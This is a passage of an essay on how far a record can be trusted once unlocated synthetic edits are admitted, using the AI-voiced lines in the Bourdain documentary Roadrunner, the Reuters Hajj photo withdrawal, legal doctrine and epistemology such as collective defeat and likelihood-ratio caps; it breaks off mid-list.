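# Records with admitted but unlocated synthetic edits: what can still be trusted

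## The problem, and the Bourdain film as its clearest case

*Roadrunner: A Film About Anthony Bourdain* is a 2021 American documentary about the chef, writer and television presenter, who died by suicide in 2018. Its director, Morgan Neville, built much of the narration from recordings of Bourdain's voice. For three lines that had no recording, he used an AI model of the voice made by a software company, and he placed the results among the genuine clips without telling the audience. He has since admitted to all three and identified one. Anyone using the film as evidence of how Bourdain spoke therefore knows that two more lines are artificial, but not which ones.

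The same difficulty can arise with any record, meaning a body of entries kept for people to rely on later, such as a film archive, a case file, a computer log or a dataset. A synthetic insertion is a machine-made entry or passage placed unmarked among genuine ones. An edit is unlocated when people know it exists but not where it is. The problem is how such edits affect the credibility of the rest of the record. In many of the best-documented cases, people tampered with the record by hand. *Roadrunner* is a cleaner example because a machine made the insertions, the director confirmed them, and their number and rough length are public.

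### How the admission came about

Helen Rosner, a magazine staff writer, watched the film before its release and took notes. She told Today in Tabs' *Open Thread* that she brought two or three dozen timestamped moments to ask about in her interview with Neville. One of them came at the end of the second act, when the artist David Choe, a friend of Bourdain's, starts to read aloud an email from him. Choe's voice fades, Bourdain's takes over, and the passage ends with the question "Are you happy?"

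People seldom record themselves reading their private email aloud, so Rosner asked Neville where the audio had come from. The New Yorker's *A Haunting New Documentary About Anthony Bourdain* reports that his team had assembled the narration from television, radio, podcasts and audiobooks, but he wanted Bourdain's voice for three quotations that Bourdain had never recorded. He gave about a dozen hours of recordings to a software company, which made a model of the voice. Viewers probably could not tell which other lines were synthetic, he added, "and you're not going to know."

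Rosner recalled Neville saying he was glad she had asked about the AI voiceovers, because he had been wanting to talk about them and nobody had brought them up. He also raised the subject unprompted in an interview published the day before the film opened, SlashFilm's *'Roadrunner' Features Some Anthony Bourdain Voiceovers Created Using Artificial Intelligence*, and gave the interviewer an example off the record. It was an odd sort of concealment, because he was happy for people to know that the lines existed but would not give the audience the list.

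The synthetic lines are a small part of the 118-minute film. Rosner (2021), in *The Ethics of a Deepfake Anthony Bourdain Voice*, put their total length at 45 seconds. The film's representatives said it was less than 60 seconds, according to The Star's *Anthony Bourdain's AI-faked voice in new documentary sparks backlash* (2021).

Whether Bourdain's family had agreed is a separate dispute, but it has some bearing on how far Neville's word can be trusted. He told GQ that he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor to make sure they "were cool with that." Ottavia Busia, Bourdain's former wife, replied on Twitter that she was certainly not the one who had said so. Neville then wrote to Rosner that the AI voice had been part of his first pitch, that he had not meant to imply that Busia thought Bourdain would have liked it, and that nobody had ever expressed reservations to him.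 Busia remembered the idea coming up in an early conversation but had not realised that Neville had gone through with it. She believed he thought he had everyone's approval. The two accounts nearly agree that he mentioned the plan, nobody objected, and he took that for approval. Neville did not lie, but once Busia disputed his claim to have checked, it weakened to a claim that nobody had objected. Nobody outside the production is in a position to dispute his word on the two unnamed lines.

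The criticism extended beyond the 45 seconds of AI-generated audio to the rest of the film. Jacobin's *Anthony Bourdain Deserved a Realer Documentary Than Roadrunner* (2021) argued that the AI voice and a staged finale undercut the reliability of the entire film. Portside reported that Neville had paid for Choe to deface a mural of Bourdain in the closing scene. Rosner complained to Today in Tabs that people now seemed to think the whole documentary was false, which it was not.

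Neville has confirmed only the email as synthetic. The voice-security company Pindrop searched the soundtrack for the other lines, and Simonite's *Are These the Hidden Deepfakes in the Anthony Bourdain Movie* discussed the clips under suspicion. In February 2026, while promoting a film about Paul McCartney, Neville said on a podcast that he had talked to all of Bourdain's friends about the technique and that it had felt to him like "an Easter egg." Audiences can normally find an Easter egg, but *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI*, the Daily Beast's report on the remark, noted that he had still not revealed the other two instances. He also said that he had not used the technique in a documentary since and would hesitate to do so again. In autumn 2025, the AI specialist Dominic Lees had told a conference that he no longer trusted Neville's films.

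### What the synthetic voice falsified

Neville's defence is better than many of his angry early critics allowed, because Bourdain wrote the words and only the voice is artificial. The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'* quotes Neville as telling GQ, "I wasn't putting words into his mouth." He had wanted Bourdain to narrate from beyond the grave, like the dead screenwriter in *Sunset Boulevard*. Bourdain had once imitated that film on his own show by floating face down in a hotel pool.

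Others pointed to precedents in documentary film-making. Jason Sheehan had reviewed the film for NPR before the admission. In *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* (Limbong, 2021), he asked whether this was so different from Ken Burns having Sam Waterston read Abraham Lincoln's letters. Sheehan would object if Burns made Lincoln praise the new Subaru Outback, but Neville had done nothing of that kind. Lydia Tenaglia, a consulting producer on *Roadrunner* and a long-time collaborator of Bourdain's, told MovieMaker in 2022 that documentary makers use re-creations and manipulate archive footage all the time. She said that there were three synthetic lines and that "those were his words."

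The comparison with Waterston supports much of the defence but not all of it, because nobody who watches Burns's series thinks Lincoln made a recording. An insertion can falsify the content (what the person said or wrote) or the performance (the pace, the tone, the catch in the voice). It can also create a false belief that a recording exists, and so that the person spoke these words aloud on some actual day. Sheehan's Subaru would falsify the content. Waterston's performance is openly not Lincoln's, so it deceives nobody about the delivery or the existence of a recording.

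The email's content is sound so far as anyone can tell, and Choe reads the opening himself on camera. But any weariness a viewer hears in "Are you happy?" came from a model and the editing, so the line is good evidence of what Bourdain wrote to a friend but no evidence of how he sounded when he was low. A viewer would also naturally conclude that Bourdain had once recorded himself reading the message aloud, which would be a striking thing for an unhappy man to have done, but as far as anyone knows he never did.

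The defence that Bourdain wrote all three lines is weaker for the two unnamed ones, because nobody can compare a line with its written source without knowing which line it is. For those two, we have only the production's word. Neville's descriptions have also been loose. He told SlashFilm that the material came from Bourdain's books or from an article, yet the one line he has named in public came from a private email. These statements are consistent, since he was speaking generally and the other two lines may well come from print. But if they do, they will be harder to spot. The email line stood out because Bourdain was so unlikely to have recorded it, whereas he did record audiobooks, so a sentence from a book would not raise the same suspicion.

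The genuine audio was edited too. The editors, Eileen Meyer and Aaron Wickenden, assembled narration from clips, interviews, audiobooks and show outtakes, as film editors ordinarily do. Splicing can mislead even when every word is authentic, for example if an editor lays a cheerful remark from one year over footage from a much worse one. Still, each spliced piece comes from a tape of Bourdain speaking, and a sceptic who found the tape could hear what he said before and after, whereas the three AI lines can be traced to a text at most.

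### Four states of a record

An edit's effect on people who rely on a record depends on what they know about the edit. The edits in *Roadrunner* went unsuspected until 15 July 2021. Almost nobody had noticed them, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain's voice are only a taste of what's coming* observed. Tallerico (2021) reviewed the film without knowing about them, and the site later ran his review with a note saying he had filed it before the news. Viewers at that stage had misplaced confidence in the film and saw no decision to make about whether to trust it.

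Since then, two of the edits have been known to exist but have not been located. Knowing about them is little help in hearing them. IPilogue's *Did Anthony Bourdain Actually Say That* describes going to the film with the news in mind, expecting to pick out the false voice easily, and being unable to do so during the screening.

The email line is now a located edit, so a viewer can rely on its words and disregard its delivery. A film can therefore contain both located and unlocated edits, and identifying one line doesn't help a viewer locate the others.

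It is best to mark edits when they are made. In *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), a documentary about activists who rescue people from anti-gay purges, the director David France replaced his subjects' faces to protect them and left a slight shimmer around their heads so that viewers would notice. Sam Gregory, programme director of the human-rights organisation Witness, described this to Rosner as "creative signalling." The mark has to be on the edit itself, or at least point to it. Rosner told Today in Tabs that she would have liked a "simulated voice" caption or, failing that, a mention in the promotional material. The caption would have identified each synthetic line. A general notice that the film contained some AI narration would have been more honest than silence, but viewers still could not have told which lines were synthetic, as is the case now with the two that remain unidentified.

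Known but unlocated edits are easy to confuse with the general worry that any recording might be a deepfake. A case from the same week as the *Roadrunner* news shows the difference. After the assassination of Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, a voice message from his wounded widow, Martine Moïse, appeared, and the news site AyiboPost reported that two groups of experts had found that the voice differed from hers in earlier recordings. Language Log's *Deep fake audio* concluded that the message was almost certainly not a deepfake. The groups had used standard speaker-verification software, which nobody had tested on a speaker with several gunshot wounds, and the recording had odd breath noises that a synthetic voice would be unlikely to produce.

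That answer was available because the Haitian recording might have contained no synthetic speech. *Roadrunner* is known to contain some beyond the email, so clearing some lines increases the doubt about the rest. Suppose the film has 100 other lines of narration, two of them synthetic, and nothing distinguishes one line from another (these figures are invented). Each line then has a 2% chance of being synthetic. If a researcher traces 50 of them to original tapes, those 50 are safe, and the chance for each of the others rises to 4%. Under a general worry about deepfakes, clearing one recording gives no reason to trust the next one less, and may even be a reason to trust it more.

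Neville could quickly identify the synthetic lines in *Roadrunner*, but nobody can settle the general worry about synthetic media. In *Voice clone of Anthony Bourdain prompts synthetic media ethics questions* (Hendrix, 2021), Gregory advises people to prepare rather than panic, since most voices they hear on the telephone still belong to real people. That is sensible advice about phone calls, but it doesn't help anyone decide which lines of *Roadrunner* to quote.

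### Measuring the damage and checking an entry

The contamination share is the fraction of a record's entries that are not genuine, so it means little unless we state which entries are being counted. *Roadrunner* runs for 7,080 seconds, so 45 seconds of AI voice gives a share of about 0.64%, and 60 seconds would give about 0.85%. These figures are too low for a person who wants to quote Bourdain's narration, because most of the running time consists of interviews and footage that nobody suspects of containing a cloned voice. That person should count only the narration. If it came to fifteen minutes (again an invented figure), 45 seconds would be 5% of it.

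Provenance is the documented history of where an entry came from and who has held it. Neville told SlashFilm that his team had copied Bourdain's most substantial lines into a 500-page spreadsheet and sorted them by theme, such as food, travel or childhood. If the spreadsheet had also listed the tape and date for each line, it would have been a provenance record, and the synthetic lines would have been identifiable as the ones with no tape.

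Such a spreadsheet would still have been Neville's own document, so it could not serve as an independent anchor. An independent anchor is evidence for an entry that the person or system that made the edits could not have altered. CNN broadcast Bourdain's series *Parts Unknown* for years before Neville began work on the film, and he could not change the copies other people already had. A line of narration that matches one of those broadcasts is genuine, whether or not anyone trusts Neville. Anchors can also be partial. Choe's own copy of the email would confirm the words but would not show whether the voice reading them was synthetic.

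Few records have independent confirmation for every entry, and people disagree about what to do with the entries that lack it. Some would reject the whole record, arguing that once a keeper has hidden false entries among true ones, no entry can be trusted on the record's authority alone. Others would lower their confidence in each entry only as far as the share of false entries and the evidence about that entry require. Still others put the burden on the record's keeper, and would count doubt about any entry against the keeper until the keeper resolves it.

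## The case for rejecting the whole record

The case for rejecting all of *Roadrunner* over less than a minute of artificial speech rests on how people judge whether a line is genuine, more than on the length of the edits. Anyone who quotes a line of the narration relies on the facts that it sounds like Bourdain, suits the scene and appears in a documentary by a well-known director. The two unidentified synthetic lines share all three features. A sceptic can argue that if these features are enough to get a fake accepted, they cannot show that the other lines are genuine, and that a line with nothing else in its favour should count for nothing. Richard Gibson, a bioethicist who wrote about the film, asked what else viewers are "justified in doubting" if they cannot be sure that its words are genuine. On the strict view, they should doubt everything for which the film is the only evidence.

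Two philosophical arguments support this view, and courts and news agencies have acted on something like it to deter tampering.

### Fake barns and fake scans

In 1976 the philosopher Alvin Goldman published a thought experiment that he credited to his colleague Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside when he points at a building and correctly says that it is a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road, or that he has pointed at the only real one. According to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021), most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) deny that Henry knows it is a barn, even though his eyesight is good and his belief is true, because he could so easily have pointed at a façade and believed the same thing.

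Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, gives a similar case involving synthetic media. Derek, a radiologist, checks a batch of scans for lung tumours. A hacker has added fake tumours to the other scans in the batch, but Derek opens a genuine one and correctly concludes that it is clear. Matthews argues that Derek does not know this, since he could just as easily have opened another patient's file. The story is less far-fetched than Henry's because it comes from an experiment at an Israeli hospital in which, by Matthews's account, radiologists failed to identify the fake tumours 90% of the time. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the faked scans after the researchers had told them about the fakes.

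Nearly all of the lines in *Roadrunner* are genuine, so it is not much like Henry's district. Matthews's second version of Derek's case, with only one fake in the batch, fits it better, and philosophers' theories give different answers about that version. Duncan Pritchard holds that a true belief is knowledge only if it owes a good deal to the person's own abilities and there is no "close" possible world in which the same basis would have led to a false belief. A close world differs only slightly from the actual one, but it need not be probable. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, for example, but little would have to change for it to win. By this standard, Derek lacks knowledge even if there is only one fake. John Greco requires only that a person's abilities almost always produce true beliefs in the surroundings in question, so he would deny that Derek knows in the first version and,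 Matthews argues, accept that he knows in the second.

Pritchard's condition helps the case for rejecting a whole record because it does not depend on how much of the record is synthetic. Two synthetic lines in a hundred count against the record as much as fifty would, provided that the person quoting could easily have picked one of the two. Matthews sees this as a problem because it would rule out knowledge from online videos in general, since anyone watching a genuine video could easily have been watching a sophisticated deepfake. He offers Greco's theory as one way to avoid that result.

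His reasoning about the single fake is also questionable. He thinks Pritchard would probably say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn if the district has only one façade, yet would say that Derek lacks knowledge if there is one fake scan, partly because a world with a few deepfakes resembles our own. But Pritchard's condition depends on how easily the believer could have gone wrong where he is. If Henry could easily have pointed at the one façade, he is no better off than Derek. For *Roadrunner*, we should therefore ask how easily a particular person could have chosen a synthetic line. Someone collecting Bourdain's most intimate remarks about happiness could very easily have done so, because the email line is such a remark. Someone looking for his views on street food probably runs less risk.

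Not everyone accepts the verdict on the original barn case, either. Ernest Sosa, whose work is central to this area of epistemology, has argued that Henry does know, at least in a basic sense. Matthews cites several studies in which people without philosophical training were also willing to say that Henry knows. Matthews expects fewer people to say this about realistic cases like Derek's, but he reports no test of it.

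Another difference is that Henry and Derek don't know there are fakes around, while anyone who has followed the news about *Roadrunner* does. This makes the viewer's position worse in one way. Henry's confidence is reasonable, if lucky, but a viewer who flatly asserts that Bourdain spoke a certain line is ignoring something she has been told. However, she can say that the line is probably genuine, an option Henry lacks. Even if she doesn't know that the line is genuine, she still has evidence that it is. If two lines in a hundred are synthetic, as in the earlier invented example, that evidence would justify 98% confidence in a line picked at random.

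### Collective defeat

John Pollock's principle of collective defeat goes further and implies that the viewer is not even entitled to believe that the line is genuine. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Pollock, 1986) uses the principle to resolve the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, which concerns a fair lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which will win.

1. Each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, which is a good reason to believe that it will lose. Pollock calls such a reason "prima facie", meaning that it justifies the belief unless something defeats it.
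2. The reason is equally good for every ticket.
3. Anyone who believed of every ticket that it would lose would have to conclude that no ticket will win, which is false.
4. Take ticket number 7. If all the other tickets lose, number 7 must win. The reasons for thinking that the others will lose therefore combine into an argument that number 7 will win.
5. An argument is as good as its weakest link, according to Pollock, so this argument is just as good as the original one for thinking that number 7 will lose. The two cancel out.
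6. The same is true of every other ticket, so nobody is warranted in believing of any ticket that it will lose.

Suppose a person already has warrant to believe R, and the claims P₁ to Pₙ together contradict R but would not if any one of them were left out. Then R and all but one of the claims entail that the remaining claim is false, whichever one it is. If the reasons for the claims are equally good and nothing else defeats them, none of the claims is warranted.

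The film fits this pattern, except that it has two synthetic lines where the lottery has one winner. For any two of the hundred lines, if the other 98 are genuine, those two must be the synthetic pair. The reasons for trusting the 98 are therefore also a reason for distrusting each of the two. Since this applies to every line, Pollock's principle implies that no viewer is warranted in believing that any particular line is genuine.

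The most doubtful step is the one about the weakest link. A line picked at random has a 98% chance of being genuine. The chance that a particular set of 98 lines is entirely genuine, leaving the other two as the fakes, is one in 4,950. Pollock treats the arguments for and against the line as equally good because each premise in the long argument has the same support as the single premise in the short one. Anyone who reasons in probabilities will think the two arguments are far from equal and see no reason for them to cancel out.

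Pollock gives another argument for the same conclusion in *Justification and Defeat* (1994). Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. The ticket is worth about a thousand dollars on average, so it is plainly rational to buy it. But a person who was justified in believing that the ticket would lose, and not merely that it was unlikely to win, would have no reason to buy it at any price. Pollock concludes that nobody is justified in believing that it will lose. Kyburg and the computer scientists Etherington, Kraus and Perlis disagreed, and thought it reasonable to conclude of any single ticket that it will lose. Pollock's argument carries over well to the film. A biographer who simply believed that a line was genuine would see no point in looking for the tape before basing a chapter on the line, and she clearly ought to look.

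But the ticket buyer acts on the odds, and Pollock doesn't object, because he separates what to believe from what to do. He argues that a doctor whose evidence is tied between two diseases should admit the tie, then work out whether treating for either is better than waiting. Collective defeat therefore rules out stating flatly that Bourdain said a given line on tape, but people can still use the line in ways that allow for the chance that it is synthetic.

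The principle also applies only to claims with equally good support. A line that matches an old broadcast of *Parts Unknown* has better support than the rest, so the principle doesn't cover it. Nor does it cover an interview with one of Bourdain's friends, since nobody has suggested that the production cloned anyone else's voice. It covers only the candidate set, meaning all the places where a detected edit could be, given the evidence. For *Roadrunner*, that is the narration nobody has traced to a recording, which is much less than the whole film.

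### Ordinary mistakes and planted entries

Collective defeat seems to prove too much. Almost every long record, such as a parish register, a hospital file or an encyclopedia, contains a mistake somewhere. If one false entry in an unknown place removed the warrant for all the others, hardly anyone would be warranted in believing anything they had looked up.

Pollock was aware of the difficulty, a version of the preface paradox, in which an author stands by every claim in a book yet expects it to contain an error. He answers that books are unlike lotteries. As the other tickets in a lottery lose, the last one becomes more likely to win, but finding that the other claims in a book are true does not make the last one more likely to be false. If anything, it suggests that the author is careful.

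Defenders of total rejection can use this answer too, and add that a planted entry is nothing like an accidental error. They are right that *Roadrunner* resembles the lottery. A reader who checked all but one of the claims in a history book and found them correct would conclude that this book was an exception and had no errors. But someone who traced every line of the film's narration but two to its source would conclude that those two were synthetic, not that Neville had been mistaken about using a voice model.

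However, the difference here comes from proof that false entries exist, and it would be the same if they were honest mistakes. A bookkeeper whose columns do not balance knows that at least one entry is wrong. Each unchecked entry is probably right but might be wrong, just as a lottery ticket will probably lose but might win. Bookkeepers look for the mistake, and meanwhile they keep using the ledger to see which customers have paid. If it is wrong to reject the whole ledger, the lottery comparison alone cannot justify rejecting the whole film.

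It does matter that an insertion was deliberate, but this counts against the defenders' argument. Someone who plants an entry chooses where to put it, whereas a slip can happen almost anywhere. Neville wanted Bourdain's voice for particular quotations that no recording supplied, so the likeliest candidates are lines that also exist in writing and matter to the story. A viewer who knows this should suspect those lines more than a passing joke about an airport. But collective defeat depends on having no reason to doubt one entry more than another. The more a viewer can infer from the forger's motives, the less the principle applies, and the stronger the case for doubting some entries much more than others.

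### Making tampering expensive

Even if the genuine entries deserve some belief, disregarding them may help deter tampering. People who add a false entry to a record risk little if they lose only that entry when someone notices.

In Pigot's Case (1614), English judges set out the rule that a material alteration makes a deed void, even if a stranger makes it without the knowledge of the person entitled under the deed. Pigot owed money under a bond to which a stranger had added words describing the creditor as a sheriff. He lost because the judges thought the added words immaterial. In *Master v Miller* (1791), Lord Kenyon explained that the rule was meant to ensure that nobody could attempt a fraud without risking a loss if it was discovered.

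The rule against enforcing altered deeds would apply to a machine's insertion as well as a clerk's, because the policy behind it does not depend on the method of alteration. But a court may refuse to enforce an altered deed even when it knows exactly what the deed said before, so the rule is not about credibility. The rule also works because the loss normally falls on someone who had charge of the deed and stood to gain from it, whereas historians who refuse to use *Roadrunner* bear most of the loss themselves. That loss would be small where Bourdain's broadcasts and audiobooks survive elsewhere, and larger for outtakes that the public may have no other way of hearing.

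The courts' treatment of lying witnesses is closer to the problem of belief. In 1822 the American judge Joseph Story wrote that courts were bound to apply the old maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything", to deliberate falsehoods. American courts now generally let jurors decide whether to apply it. Under New York's standard criminal instructions, for example, jurors who find that a witness intentionally lied about a material fact may disregard all of the testimony or accept whatever part they find truthful. The maxim concerns human liars, but its history is relevant to any record with planted entries because judges, who had every reason to discourage perjury, still came to allow for the possibility that a liar had told the truth about something else.

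Reuters rejected a photographer's whole record in August 2006, in another case of human tampering. Bloggers noticed that Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer, had apparently used editing software to add smoke to a picture of bombed buildings in Beirut. The agency then found a second picture, of an Israeli F-16, in which one flare had become three. Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006) reported that the agency removed all 920 of his photographs from its database, although its picture editor, Tom Szlukovenyi, said the checks so far had shown that not all of them were altered. He called the removal precautionary. According to Fox News, he also acknowledged that the two pictures had undermined trust in Hajj's entire body of work.

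Both pictures were among 43 that Hajj had sent directly to the global picture desk since the war began, bypassing the Beirut editor who handled most of his work. Most of the 920 were sports photographs, many from outside Lebanon. Reuters could have withdrawn the 43 and kept the sports photographs. In January 2007 its editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, wrote that senior staff had examined all the other photographs from the conflict and found no manipulation. EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007) pointed out that he did not mention whether anyone had checked Hajj's 920.

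Reuters had located both fakes, so uncertainty about where they were cannot explain the withdrawal. The agency had stopped trusting Hajj, and it had plenty of other photographs to sell. Dominic Lees had a similar reaction to Neville. According to The Daily Beast, he told the conference that he could not watch another of Neville's documentaries without thinking "You deliberately deceived me", and that the trust between film-maker and audience was "completely gone". His reaction is understandable, but it extends to films in which nobody has found a synthetic line. It may be a fair judgement about Neville, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular recording is genuine, just as Hajj's record in Beirut is little help in judging his football pictures.

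Total rejection also discourages confession. Neville talked about the synthetic voice willingly. Had he known that doing so would make the whole film worthless as evidence, he would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, and viewers would now be trusting all three lines. If the penalty ended when he identified the remaining two, he would have a reason to identify them.

Still, some kind of punishment may be necessary if people are to keep trusting recordings. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that this trust has always depended on both the camera and a community that makes, edits and publishes recordings under shared norms and treats manipulation as misconduct. A fake breaches those norms and makes recordings somewhat less reliable, but not useless.

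Habgood-Coote supports this with the history of photographs faked by hand. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold pictures of customers with ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert used actors and pasted-in heads to produce scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. American newspapers commonly touched up their pictures in the 1880s and 1890s, and a photography magazine editor wrote in 1898 that "everybody" faked. Press photography became more trustworthy when photographers made a professional commitment to the facts and turned "faker" into an insult. Habgood-Coote argues that, because deceptive manipulation has been so common, anyone who now thinks deepfakes make recordings untrustworthy would have to be just as sceptical about recordings in general.

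This is a good answer to anyone who would give up on documentaries because of *Roadrunner*. It helps less with *Roadrunner* itself, because film-makers' general honesty is poor evidence about a film whose director is known to have left synthetic lines unmarked. Habgood-Coote's account also gives some support to what Reuters did, if norms protect trust only when people enforce them. The agency had a strict rule against doctoring pictures and constantly reminded its photographers of it, and everyone could see what Hajj had lost by breaking it. Documentary film had no settled rule about synthetic voices in 2021, and Tenaglia could defend the three lines as ordinary re-creation. Lees's refusal to trust Neville may help to establish such a rule, whether or not it is a fair judgement of the other films.

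## The case for discounting in proportion

Refusing to trust Neville may be good for documentary film-making, but it wastes evidence, since nearly all of the narration in *Roadrunner* is genuine. The obvious alternative is to keep using the record and lower confidence in each entry only as much as the known insertions require, as people already do with encyclopedias.

### Believing each entry and doubting the whole

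The philosopher David Makinson described the logic of this attitude in a three-page article, *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), whose title Pollock later reused. Makinson noticed that some authors not only accept responsibility for any errors in their books but also say outright that there are some. His example was the mathematician R. L. Wilder, whose preface to a 1952 textbook thanked his colleagues and absolved them of the errors "to be found herein."

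An author whose readers have corrected her earlier books has good reason to expect mistakes in the new one. She believes each sentence in it, or she would have changed it, but she also believes that at least one of them is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson still thought she was behaving very rationally. He tentatively suggested that each of her beliefs can be rational although the set of them is not. He admitted that this had a "perhaps unwelcome" consequence, because she would have to change her beliefs to make the whole set rational.

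The same distinction applies to a record with admitted insertions. A reader can reasonably believe any one entry while also believing that a few entries are false. She makes a mistake only if she treats the whole collection as true. She would not be justified in believing even the single entry under Pollock's principle of collective defeat, but she can avoid that dispute by stating how probable the entry is.

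Suppose a record has 1,000 entries, three of which are synthetic and were placed at random by a machine. The chance that any given entry is synthetic is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If a reader writes a summary that draws on 20 entries, the probability that none of them is synthetic is 980/1,000 × 979/999 × 978/998, or about 0.941. The chance that her summary includes at least one synthetic entry is therefore about 5.9%. If it drew on 207 entries, it would be more likely than not to include one.

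In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson returned to the step from several separate conclusions to a single statement that they are all true. He called the step unreliable but partly rehabilitated it as a "lossy" rule. The chance that a combined statement is false is never more than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. Here the loss is therefore at most 20 times 0.3%, or 6%, which is just above the exact figure.

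How much a 5.9% risk matters depends on how the summary uses its entries. One false entry breaks the chain of custody for a parcel traced through 20 handlers, but it changes the reported share of 20 parcels that arrived late by at most five percentage points.

This gives the reader well-founded confidence, which may fall short of knowledge. Matthews considers whether Pritchard could defend our trust in most online videos by measuring risk by probability instead of by close possible worlds, but Pritchard would then lose his answer to lottery cases. A biographer can decide whether to use a line without settling whether her confidence counts as knowledge, provided she has estimated the odds correctly.

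### What a recording is worth once fakes exist

Counting the insertions gives the chance that an entry is synthetic, but not how strongly the entry supports what it reports. Don Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, offers a way to measure that support, using Brian Skyrms's account of how signals carry information. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) explain in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* that a video R carries the information that an event S happened if the video is more probable when S happened than when it did not, that is, if P(R | S) > P(R | not-S). The larger the first probability is relative to the second, the more information the video carries.

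The likelihood ratio, P(R | S) divided by P(R | not-S), is how many times more probable an entry is if the event it reports happened than if it did not. A ratio of 1 means the entry is no evidence either way. A reader multiplies the ratio by the odds she gave the event before she saw the entry to get her new odds.

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that have evolved the stripes of the venomous coral snake. Without mimics, stripes reliably indicate venom. As mimics multiply, a harmless snake becomes more likely to have stripes, so the likelihood ratio falls even though the coral snakes have not changed. Genuine videos likewise lose value as evidence when convincing fakes spread. The loss also depends on the viewer's expertise, since, as Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes*, the mimics may confuse a novice but not a snake specialist.

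Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate the effect with a video of a politician committing a crime. The video has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 afterwards. If nothing else has changed, the odds have dropped from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio is a ninth of what it was. They agree with Fallis that deepfakes do some harm of this kind but doubt that it is serious. Animal signals survive mimicry because honest signallers and receivers often want the same thing, faking tends to take a lot of effort or resources, and some animals punish cheats. Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that similar pressures keep most photographs and videos genuine.

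That is a reasonable argument about photography at large, but those pressures did not stop Neville, as a viewer of *Roadrunner* knows. Their example of flowers that imitate others full of pollen is more useful here. An insect that loses little by visiting a fake, and a lot by missing a real flower, may do well to keep visiting even if fakes outnumber real flowers. If the fakes are carnivorous, a few may be enough to keep it away. Similarly, a fan who repeats a line from the film at dinner and a biographer who bases a chapter on it can agree on the odds that it is synthetic and still treat it differently.

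Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, objects that Fallis treats all deepfakes as equally damaging. He imagines an educational film in which a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt does things the real Roosevelt did, with some invented small talk in the background. Copies of the film could become as numerous as genuine pictures of Roosevelt without misleading anyone about how he conducted the war.

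Sorell's objection is a good reason to attach the likelihood ratio to a particular claim rather than to a whole recording. If Neville's account is right, a synthetic line in *Roadrunner* has a high ratio for the claim that Bourdain wrote the words and a ratio of about 1 for the claim that he spoke them aloud.

### The most that one entry can prove

Fallis's measure limits how strongly an entry can support the event it reports. If the event did not happen, someone could still have inserted the entry, with probability *f*. Honest mistakes might also produce it, so the probability of finding the entry without the event is at least *f*. The probability of finding it if the event did happen is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/*f*.

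For example, if *f* is 1% for each of two entries in a hypothetical log of office visitors, the cap is 100.

One entry records that a courier called on Tuesday afternoon. The reader already thought this as likely as not, so the entry raises her odds from even to at most 100 to one, a probability of about 99%. The other entry records that the finance director came in at 3 a.m. on Christmas Day. The reader would have put the chance of that at one in 10,000, and the entry raises it to about one in 100 at most. She can rely on the log for the courier, but she should still think the director's visit almost certainly did not happen, even though the two entries look equally authentic.

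More detail in the entry does not raise the cap if a machine could have invented that detail too. A second entry in the same log may not help much either. Anyone who inserted the director's arrival would probably have inserted his departure, so the chance of finding both without a visit is still close to 1%. Independent evidence is far more useful. If a taxi firm's own records showed the journey, and such a record were 100 times more probable with the visit than without it, the claim would rise to about even odds.

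*f* is different from the contamination share, though the two are easy to confuse. In the 1,000-entry record, 0.3% of the entries are synthetic, but the chance that a random insertion would describe the finance director at 3 a.m. on Christmas Day is far smaller, so the cap is far higher than 333. If somebody with access to the log wanted the director dismissed, however, *f* for that entry might be 50%, and the cap would be 2.

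Motive therefore matters as much as numbers. Harris argues that our evidence is weakened by the propensity of convincing, relevant fakes to exist, which depends largely on people's abilities and motives. On his account, evidence can be weakened even when no fake exists, as when a viewer sees a genuine video of a politician using a slur but the politician's opponents had been about to release a fake one. The ability to make fakes is not enough to weaken evidence. A forger could fake a politician uttering a platitude as easily as a slur, but we have much less reason to doubt the platitude, since hardly anyone would bother to fake it.

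Improbable claims start with low odds, and they are often surprising or damaging, which makes them more likely to be worth inventing and so lowers their cap under this rule. A proportional discount therefore varies by entry, from almost none for the routine contents of a log to one that can leave the most sensational entry close to worthless as evidence.

Survey research offers an example where *f* is close to 1. Researchers used to treat coherent answers as a sign that a person had filled in the questionnaire. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent whose answers were as coherent and plausible as a human's, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume this. If an agent almost always answers coherently, coherence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that a human answered.

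### Bounds on a total

People often use a record for overall figures, such as the share of patients who recovered or of customers who complained, and for these they don't need a probability for each entry. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski showed how to put limits on the true figure without knowing which entries are false or what they contain.

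Let *Q* be the share of all entries that have some feature, and let *p* be the largest contamination share the reader thinks possible. In the worst case, the contamination share is exactly *p*.

1. The observed share mixes two groups. If *a* is the share with the feature among genuine entries and *b* is the share among insertions, then *Q* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.
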